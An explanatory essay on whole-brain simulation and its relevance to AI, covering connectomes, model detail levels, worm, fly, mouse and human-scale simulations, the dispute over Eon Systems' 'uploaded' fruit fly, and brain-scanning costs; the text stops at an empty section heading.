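# Whole-Brain Simulation, Artificial Intelligence and the Connection of Computers to Living Brains

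## What is whole-brain simulation, and how could it advance AI?

Whole-brain simulation means running a computer model of an entire brain, whether a worm's, a fly's or a person's. These models vary widely in how faithful they are. Some treat each nerve cell as little more than a switch and guess at most of the wiring. The most ambitious version, whole-brain emulation, would copy a brain's parts and their effects on one another so closely that the copy behaves as the brain does, and for the same reasons. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, not even a worm. Most people in the field want to understand the brain and treat its diseases, but the work also matters for artificial intelligence, because a working emulation of a human brain would be a computer program with human abilities.

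### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own, usually as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Incoming signals raise or lower the cell's voltage, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike down a long fibre towards other neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 to 4 spikes a second as the usual average resting rate for human neurons in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

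A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. The strength of that effect can change with use, so synapses both carry signals and store information, according to the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (2025). The changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain learns and remembers are called plasticity. The best-known rule of plasticity is Hebb's, which Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives in its popular form: "Cells that fire together, wire together." The neuroscientist Henry Markram was among the first to test a stricter version of the rule systematically, by varying the delay between the two cells' spikes.

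A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace the fibres from slice to slice. The result is like a circuit diagram with many component values missing. For instance, different receptor proteins look the same under an electron microscope, and a dead brain has no activity to record.

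The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, adds about 84 billion other cells, mostly the supporting cells known as glia, and places only 16 billion of the neurons in the cortex. Most of the rest sit in the cerebellum, a compact structure at the back of the head. The number of synapses is much less certain. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), uses a figure of 170 trillion for the whole brain. But the most precise count that Zanichelli and colleagues report, 164 trillion give or take 17%, is for the neocortex alone, and they give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the brain as a whole. It all runs on about 20 watts, according to Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*

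Most of the information needed to copy a particular brain is in the synapses. The LessWrong essay allows about 100 bits for each one, to record which neurons it connects and its location, strength and type. That comes to about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) in total, and the settings of the neurons themselves add less than 1%.

### Copying without understanding

In the 1980s and 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and projected when affordable computers would match it. Their comparisons made it seem possible to predict when human-level AI would arrive. But a computer as fast as a brain would still need a program, which their estimates did not provide.

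In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed getting the program by copying a brain. Their central claim is that people could do this without understanding how the brain works as a whole. They would need a database of the brain's small parts and connections, plus the local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. For example, if rhythmic waves of activity help the brain bind colour and shape into one object, an accurate model of the neurons would produce those waves even if the programmers had never heard of them.

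Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would still need some theory to decide which data to collect, and some knowledge of normal brain activity to check the result. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, thought more was missing. In MIRI's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said the workshop's report was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", the problem of working out the rules that govern a system whose inner workings are unknown.

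The objection seems right, and later writers have mostly accepted it. The LessWrong essay divides the job into scanning and what it calls functionalization. Scanning recovers the state of a particular brain, much like copying the learned weights of an artificial neural network. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change. A perfect scan is useless without these rules, and a connectome supplies very few of them.

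### Simulation, emulation and language models

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces the working of an old machine's processor and memory so that the old software runs on a new one. They also gave it a formal definition. Describe the brain by a state $x(t)$ that changes under input $I$ by a rule $f$, and that produces an output through a function $g$:

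$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A computer model has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The strict definition is too demanding because brains are probably chaotic, so even a very accurate copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

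The difference matters most in new situations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

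General-purpose language models learn from vast amounts of text that people have produced, but their architecture is different from the brain's. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's feathers and muscles. (He has also used the term "brain simulator" more loosely, telling the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that language models are brain simulators "in a sense" because they replicate some human behaviour.) Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird, so the analogy gives no reason to think that AI unlike the brain must stop short of human ability. But birds may still have tricks that aeroplane designers have missed, and much of the interest of brain simulation for AI depends on whether brains have tricks that AI designers have missed.

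### How much detail is enough?

A brain model can represent anything from whole regions to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. The two coarsest treat mental functions or entire brain regions as modules. The other nine are as follows.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
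| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of signalling and metabolic chemicals |
| 7–9. Proteins | The above, plus protein levels, gene activity, and the structure and location of protein complexes |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
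| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

The standard example of level 4 is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one voltage, $V$, which obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $I(t)$ is the summed input from other neurons, $R$ is the cell's electrical resistance, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the model neuron spikes and resets. Modellers call this a point neuron because it does not include where on the cell each input arrives. That location affects how a real neuron responds, so level 5 models divide each cell into compartments with their own voltages, which takes perhaps a hundred times as much computation.

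Lower in the table, the modeller needs less insight, because the physics of molecules is well understood, but far more data and computing power. Modellers therefore hope to stop as high in the table as possible. That works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine detail beneath it. Computers have scale separation, so one can emulate a chip from its logic without modelling the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict their large-scale behaviour without also simulating the small eddies. If the brain had no scale separation at any level, emulation would be infeasible.

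In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most of the experts favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model would do, and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9. These were educated guesses by a small group, and the question remains open. Zanichelli and colleagues still list glia, hormones, signalling peptides and direct electrical contacts between neurons as possibly necessary. Experiments are slow to settle the question partly because different combinations of settings can produce much the same activity, so a model that matches a recording may still have the wrong mechanism.

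There may well also be no single right level of detail, because the detail required depends on how long the emulation has to run. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over a few seconds and more lastingly over minutes to hours, and they form and disappear over days or weeks. The LessWrong essay argues that the fast responses are fairly robust, since people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but that learning is delicate, because sleep loss, common drugs and even a change to one building block of one enzyme can alter memory or style of thought. The contrast is less sharp than the essay suggests, since a sedative changes how neurons respond immediately as well as what they store. Still, it is a good reason to expect that simple model neurons might produce plausible behaviour for a few seconds but fail badly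 over a week.

Most existing demonstrations avoid the problem by leaving out lasting plasticity. The result is a frozen emulation, a brain model whose connection strengths never change. It can react to events but cannot form lasting memories of them, which would severely limit its usefulness as an AI.

### Three routes to better AI

The most direct route is to use the running emulation itself as the advanced AI. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, starting with a parts list and a complete scan. Higher levels include a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, a copy of one recognisable individual, and an emulation that could fill a social role such as an ordinary job. For AI, the ability to do a job matters more than the likeness to an individual, and a generic human brain that preserved nobody's memories could be enough. Software can be duplicated at will, which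 is why Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic effects of copyable brains could be immense. This route needs the scan, the rules (including those for learning) and a large enough computer.

A less demanding possibility is that engineers learn principles from brain models and build them into ordinary AI. Schons compares emulation to the laboratory tools that let chemists find useful drugs in nature, and the Allen Institute hopes for AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. Partial models might be enough for this. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI developers could exploit partial emulations well before anyone had a complete one.

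There is some tension between these two routes. If researchers can copy a brain without understanding it, they may succeed without learning anything, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers might know every part and still not understand how the parts produce intelligence. I would not make too much of this, since an emulation would at least allow experiments that nobody can do on a living person, such as rerunning the same thought with one connection removed. But researchers would still need to do further work to extract the principles.

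The remaining route uses recordings of brain activity to train or adjust ordinary AI, without copying the brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to scan roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of recordings. The model will be a functional digital twin, which means it learns to predict brain activity from recordings. It will not copy the brain's wiring, because the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) gives the project's goals as faster neuroscience and better clinical care. Any benefit to AI would be a by-product, and demonstrating one would require showing that a system trained with brain data performs better than a comparable system trained without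 it.

Whether any of these routes would produce a leap depends on what AI can do by then. A leap here means a capability that AI would not otherwise have reached by about the same date. If a human emulation started work in 2050 and did an office job competently, it would be one of the great achievements of science, but it would not be a leap in AI if ordinary AI had been doing the same job for twenty years. The LessWrong essay predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, will arrive well before emulation. But a small discovery in a fly's brain could count as a leap if it gave AI an ability that engineers would otherwise have taken many more years to find.

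Connecting computers to living brains is a separate line of research. A brain-computer interface reads signals from a living brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Some researchers instead grow neurons in the laboratory, sometimes as small three-dimensional clusters called organoids, and try to compute with them. Neither approach requires a connectome or a model of a whole brain, so both could advance even if emulation never works.

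## What have simulated brains been able to do so far?

Simulated brains have not yet done much that would interest an AI company. The best-tested one, a model of a fruit fly's brain, correctly predicts which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar or when something touches its antennae. Other models have crawled, walked and steered characters through video games, usually with a lot of help from software not modeled on a brain. The largest simulation has as many neurons as a human brain but has shown no sign of thought.

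Each of these models combines measured facts with guesses, and some of the smallest are based on much better measurements than the largest.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. A typical adult has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections, or connectome, since 1986. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that an emulation needs more than a connectome.

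The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an international open-science project. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) write that it aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built a modular simulation engine so that researchers could improve one part without rebuilding the rest. Its parts include electrical models of the neurons and a fluid-dynamics model of the worm's soft body. By 2018, according to a later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, the project had connected the body model, which moves through a simulated liquid or gel, to a system for building networks of worm neurons. The developers hoped that biologists would use the result for virtual experiments, such as disabling chosen connections and watching how the worm's movement changed. OpenWorm is mainly a research tool for biologists, and it has not produced a simulated worm that behaves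 like a real one across its normal range of activities.

BAAIWorm, which a Beijing team published in 2024, went further in joining brain, body and environment. Its neurons have realistic shapes, with separate electrical compartments, and its body moves through a simulated three-dimensional environment. The team took the connections from the connectome but adjusted their strengths until the model neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings from real worms. The virtual worm then moved towards an attractive target in zigzags, as real worms do. A review of worm circuits and AI, *From small brains to smart machines* (2026), suggests that models like this one could guide the design of small, robust networks for tasks such as robot navigation. That may be right, but BAAIWorm demonstrated only steering towards a target. Neither project has shown a simulated worm learning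 to associate a smell with food, as real worms can.

The worm has not been faithfully emulated, mostly because its wiring map does not show what the connections do. One reviewer of Brunton and colleagues' *The digital sphinx* (2026), which used the worm's wiring for a different purpose, described the map as structural and unsigned, with no grounding in physiology. "Unsigned" means that the map does not show which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Most worm neurons also do not fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller needs to know how much signal each neuron passes on at each voltage, which cannot be seen in images of a dead worm.

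Modellers can adjust the unknown values until the virtual worm crawls properly. But crawling is a fairly simple repeating wave, and many sets of values can produce it. The same reviewer called earlier attempts to model the worm's nervous system and behaviour "largely unsatisfying".

### A fly brain from its wiring

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, and its behaviour includes courtship, navigation and learning. In October 2024, FlyWire, a project that combined automatic tracing with human correction, published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The first version alone took 33 person-years of proofreading, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an explanation of fly simulations for general readers.

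In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this wiring into a working model of "more than 125,000" neurons with surprisingly few additions. They started with $n_{ij}$, the number of synapses that neuron $j$ makes onto neuron $i$, which comes directly from the microscope images.

They then needed to know whether each connection excites or inhibits. Other researchers had trained software to predict from a synapse's appearance which signalling chemical it releases. Some of these chemicals mostly excite and others mostly inhibit, so each neuron $j$ gets a sign $s_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Because the signs are inferred, some are probably wrong.

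Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and all of them are identical. They have the same resting voltage, threshold, leak rate and synaptic delay, although real fly neurons differ a great deal in shape and in their electrical properties. The strength of each connection is then

$$w_{ij} = c \, s_j \, n_{ij}$$

where $c$ is a single constant for the whole brain. Mineault writes that Shiu and colleagues found it by trial and error. If $c$ is too small, signals die out before they get anywhere, and if it is too large, activity spreads everywhere. So ten excitatory synapses always push ten times as hard as one, wherever they are in the brain. Mineault's name for this approach is "YOLO sims", because it skips the usual work of fitting the model to recordings.

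To test the model, Shiu and colleagues activated particular sensory neurons in it and tracked where the activity spread. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, to predict which would make motor neurons fire. They checked these predictions in living flies with behavioural tests and optogenetics, which uses light to switch on genetically modified neurons. The model also predicted how tastes interact, for instance when a fly encounters appetising and aversive tastes together.

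Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on grooming, which involves a different sense, touch. Flies use their forelegs to clean dust off their antennae. When the researchers activated the antennae's touch-sensitive neurons in the model, a small set of neurons became active that earlier experiments had identified as the grooming circuit. The simulated circuit also responded correctly to different kinds of touch neuron.

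This is the best evidence so far that a connectome contains a lot of usable information about function. The predictions concerned particular neurons among more than 100,000, so they could easily have been wrong. But in every test, researchers switch on a known set of sensory cells and see what fires soon afterwards. This tests reflexes and gives little evidence of what the brain would do over an hour. The model has no plasticity, so it is at best a frozen emulation, and it is a crude one because its neurons are identical.

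Flies may also be unusually well suited to this method. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one individual to the next, and that their wiring provides much of what the mammalian cortex gets from learning. A method that works on circuits mostly fixed by evolution may work less well on circuits shaped by a lifetime of experience.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly in a sandpit. The fly follows a taste trail towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Beside it flickers a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Uploading an animal here means transferring it into a computer,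 so Andregg was claiming much more than having built a model.

Two days later the company explained the system in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's model. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints that its developers based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it moves in a physics engine called MuJoCo. Eon's contribution was to connect the two in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

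1. An event in the virtual world activates matching sensory neurons. For example, sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through the connectome.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into a simple command, such as "turn left".
4. The body carries out the command for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

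Most of the output neurons that Eon chose are descending neurons, which carry signals from a fly's brain down to its nerve cord (the insect equivalent of a spinal cord). A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon picked a handful whose roles other laboratories had already established:

| Behaviour | Neurons that Eon reads |
|---|---|
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forwards | oDN1 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 |
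| Feeding | MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis (the fly's mouthpart) |

Separate controllers in the body model, not the brain model, move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, but the FlyWire map covers only the brain, so Eon's model had none of these neurons. The controllers' developers had already trained them to imitate the walking of real flies, and Eon modified them slightly. Eon compares the design to a car, whose path one can predict from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, does not come from a brain model.

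Vision contributed even less. A separate network, constrained with fly wiring and trained on a visual task, predicts how the fly's visual neurons respond. Eon feeds these predictions into the brain model, but describes the resulting activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The flickering activity beside the fly in the video comes from this visual network, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate neurons for escape, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

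Like Shiu's model on its own, the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. It also has no real equivalent of hunger, tiredness or mating state, which all change how a living fly reacts to the same food.

### Was it an upload?

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling this his "most important (unheeded) advice". Hayworth has long advocated uploading, but he objected to Eon's claim. He said that in a real upload, 100,000 or more neurons would behave as they do in a living fly, and that biologists have not yet measured how each type of neuron and synapse works. He accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers still doing that work.

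The most damaging technical point, made in the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), is that the body model can already walk and groom, so almost any signal that triggers the right controller at the right time will make it look like a fly. A programmer could replace the whole connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forwards, and the video would look much the same. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, adds that the virtual world is so simple that there may be only one sensible action at each moment.

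The 91% figure is of little use because Andregg did not define it in his announcement. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree could not work out what it meant. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders could not easily check the system. The Transmitter reported that Eon had connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. But Eon says its staff chose the links between brain and body by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily", and used imitation learning to train the controllers.

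Eon is much more cautious in its technical account than in its announcement. In the account, it describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform, warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, and states that the results do not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. But by that definition, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, and so was any other model that used some real wiring.

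Andregg's more interesting claim is that the fly shows how much of a brain's function is in its architecture. Shiu's experiments on feeding and grooming give this claim some support. The video adds very little, since it would have looked similar with a much worse brain model. Eon did build a loop in which a connectome-based brain model receives sensory input from a simulated body and influences what the body does next. Such a loop could be useful for research, but so far its cognitive abilities are limited to selecting from a few reflexes.

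### A complete nervous system, and a fly that plays Doom

Eon's fly had no nerve cord, but a map of one already existed. In October 2025 an international team, which included the Janelia research campus in Virginia and Google, had described a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in a preprint (a paper posted before formal publication). Formal publication followed in September 2026, as MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced. The map, MaleCNS, has about 166,700 neurons. According to Janelia, much of its value to biologists is that they can now compare the sexes and look for the circuits behind mating and aggression, because all earlier connectomes of the fly's brain were female. For simulation, the important addition is the path from the brain to the motor neurons that work the muscles.

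Within days of the September publication, programmers had connected the map to video games. Alex Wormuth's version plays the shooting game Doom. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity triggers the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine-releasing cells, which Wormuth intended as a learning signal. Jessica Paquette used the map to play Super Mario 64. Gizmodo reported that in the video she posted, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Others tried Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

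Mineault examined the projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber version said that it had overtrained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In effect, the system had memorised a sequence of moves. Some other projects add a flexible trainable network on top of the connectome, or train the connectome's own connection strengths. Mineault thinks these are fun but that "the connectome is beside the point", because with enough training the added parts can perform the task. He thinks some real science might come out of the demonstrations, but he describes a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

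One hobby project comes closer than most. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons, using Shiu's settings, that controls a small walking machine. A webcam provides vision, and motion sensors on the machine feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. The project's developer says the Doom and Mario systems lack this feedback. But the program still adds up the activity of the left and right leg motor neurons to set the speed of two motors, and mechanical linkages produce the steps.

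The hobby project still shows that a home computer can run a simple model of an entire fly nervous system. It divides each 20 milliseconds of the fly's time into 200 steps and runs about 1.5 times faster than real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Fly simulations are limited by knowledge of what to simulate, which a larger computer would not provide.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues showed how easily a simulated fly can look convincing with the wrong brain. They connected a simulated fly's body to a network with the wiring of a worm's brain and trained the combination to walk. They called it the digital sphinx, after the mythical creature made of parts from different animals. The combination makes no biological sense, because worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

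The worm network had 302 model neurons, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses and the signalling chemicals. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's legs and body went to randomly assigned sensory neurons in the worm network. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. Brunton and colleagues trained only this last network, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies, and kept the worm's wiring fixed. After training, the virtual fly walked with realistic joint angles and well-coordinated legs.

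Brunton and colleagues argue that the worm's connectome acted merely as a source of rich, changing signals, and that a random network would have worked just as well. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia who was not involved, made a similar point about Eon's fly. He said in The Transmitter that any random network, connected to the same body in the same way, might produce a walking fly.

This explanation is plausible, but the original paper did not test it. One reviewer asked the team to shuffle the worm's wiring, or replace it with a random network, and see whether the fly still walked. Another questioned whether the result was as meaningless as it looked. Worms move in rhythmic waves, and walking is also rhythmic, so the training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuit and used it to move the fly's legs. If so, the approach might fail for behaviour that is not rhythmic, such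 as navigating by sight.

For the sphinx, Brunton and colleagues trained a network to produce every leg movement from scratch, whereas Eon used chosen neurons to trigger controllers that could already walk. The sphinx is therefore not a replica of Eon's system, whose details were not public. But both have the same weakness, which is that the ability to walk comes from the software between the brain and the body.

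### Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

Suppose that the senses deliver a signal $s$, the brain model turns it into activity $B(s)$, and everything between the brain and the limbs turns this activity into movement:

$$\text{movement} = D(B(s))$$

A viewer sees only the movement. If $D$ is a controller that can already walk, or a network flexible enough to learn to, then a good brain model, a bad one and a model of a worm's brain can all produce the same walk, so the walk is mostly evidence about $D$. The problem is worse for simple behaviours, because there are more ways to get them right by accident. It applies equally to any model with many adjustable values, whether or not the modeller used reinforcement learning.

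A useful test is one that a bad brain model would fail. The simplest is to scramble the model's wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the behaviour did not depend on the real wiring. A harder test compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful emulation should reproduce this patch without anyone programming it in, including when the fly is in the dark or standing still.

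Researchers can also silence or activate a neuron in the model and then do the same in a living fly. Shiu and colleagues did roughly this for feeding, which is why their model is better evidence than Eon's video, even though it has no body. The most demanding test, which nobody has come close to passing, would involve memory. If a particular fly learned to avoid a smell, and a copy of its brain then avoided the same smell without any training, it would be very hard to attribute the behavior to a cleverly designed controller.

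### Mouse and human scale

Other simulations are notable mainly for their size. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its neurons are more detailed than those in Shiu's model, with several electrical compartments each. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

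The modellers took the cell types and the broad pattern of connections between regions from the Allen Institute's databases. They generated the individual connections to follow known statistics rather than copying them from one mouse, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain synapse by synapse. The simulation showed that a supercomputer can run this many detailed neurons, and researchers might use later versions to study how seizures or brain waves spread. It had no body to control, did not learn, and showed no cognitive ability.

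A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built the largest model, which has 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. At its slowest, it took two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. The neurons are simple spiking units with up to 47.8 trillion synapses between them, less than a third of the best available count for the human neocortex alone.

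The wiring is the weakest part of the model because the Fudan team inferred it from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can show the large bundles of fibres that run between regions but not individual neurons or synapses. A scan might suggest that one region connects strongly to another, but the team then has to use a rule to assign the connections between millions of individual neurons. Two people with very different memories could therefore have scans that lead to nearly the same model.

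The team adjusted the model until it reproduced the slow changes in blood flow that MRI scanners record from a resting person, and it also reproduced some responses during a visual task. These comparisons do test the average activity of brain regions, but an enormous number of different networks would match such coarse recordings, and most of them would be incapable of thought. A peer reviewer of the digital sphinx paper cited Blue Brain, an earlier attempt to simulate brain tissue in great detail, as a warning that more detail does not reliably bring more understanding. The Fudan model has not held a conversation, learned a task or recalled a fact. Almost all its individual connections are guesses, so there is little reason to expect that a faster computer would make it do these things.

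## When could a human brain be emulated, and will AI get there first?

Schons's optimistic estimate puts the first emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s, but he thinks it could take decades longer. Most forecasts for AGI are earlier, so ordinary AI will probably match people at most intellectual work before anyone emulates a human brain. If an emulation arrives much sooner than Schons expects, the most likely reason is that advanced AI helped build it.

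An emulation needs a scan of a brain and the rules by which its neurons respond and change. Scanning has become much cheaper, and its remaining problems are mostly of scale. The rules have to come from experiments on living neurons and are harder to find, especially those for learning.

### Slicing and photographing

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, following them and seeing the synapses requires images in which each point covers 10 to 20 nanometres.

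Electron microscopes reach this resolution easily. Technicians stain the preserved brain with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes the cell membranes stand out. They either cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick or use an ion beam to remove even thinner layers from a block, photographing the surface after each pass. The fastest microscopes split their electron beam into 91 smaller parallel beams. They record up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts, but average between 100 and 200 million when loading and repairs are included.

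At the upper rate, 20 of these machines would take about four years to photograph a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, or $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ voxels at 10 nanometres, so the same machines would need

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{21}}{2 \times 10^{8} \text{ per second}} = 6 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ machine-years}$$

Finishing in four years would take about 48,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, and about as much again to maintain for a few years. At today's prices, buying and maintaining the microscopes alone would cost between about $50 billion and $1 trillion. Only a handful of facilities in the world now own several of these microscopes.

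The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which makes storage less of an obstacle.

X-rays can cover large volumes much faster. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific group of laboratories, images a cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But the planned resolution of 300 nanometres, though enough to follow large fibres, is far too coarse for a wiring diagram.

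### Making the brain bigger

Expansion microscopy avoids the need for electron microscopes by enlarging the brain tissue. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells evenly and carries the tissue's structure with it. After 16-fold expansion in each direction, a 50-nanometre axon is 800 nanometres wide, which is large enough to see with an ordinary laboratory microscope.

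A 2025 method called LICONN did this with mouse cortex and traced the neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy does. Another large advantage is that researchers can add glowing antibodies that attach to particular proteins. These show whether a synapse excites or inhibits and can reveal some of the direct electrical contacts between cells. Modellers of the worm and the fly have had to guess or infer much of this.

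LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need nearly 900,000 years to image a human brain. The microscope accounts for most of that time. A faster design, ExA-SPIM, records about 56 times as many voxels a second and costs only $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are still too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year.

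Those microscopes would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, and one 2026 estimate of about $4 billion for an optimised human scan is based on this calculation. The estimate shows that imaging a human brain need not cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it assumes a microscope that nobody has built and leaves out most other expenses. Sixteen-fold expansion would turn a 1.2-litre brain into about 5,000 litres of gel, which technicians would have to prepare and image in more than a million blocks. They would have to image the blocks again for each extra round of antibodies.

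The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain.

### Tracing the neurons

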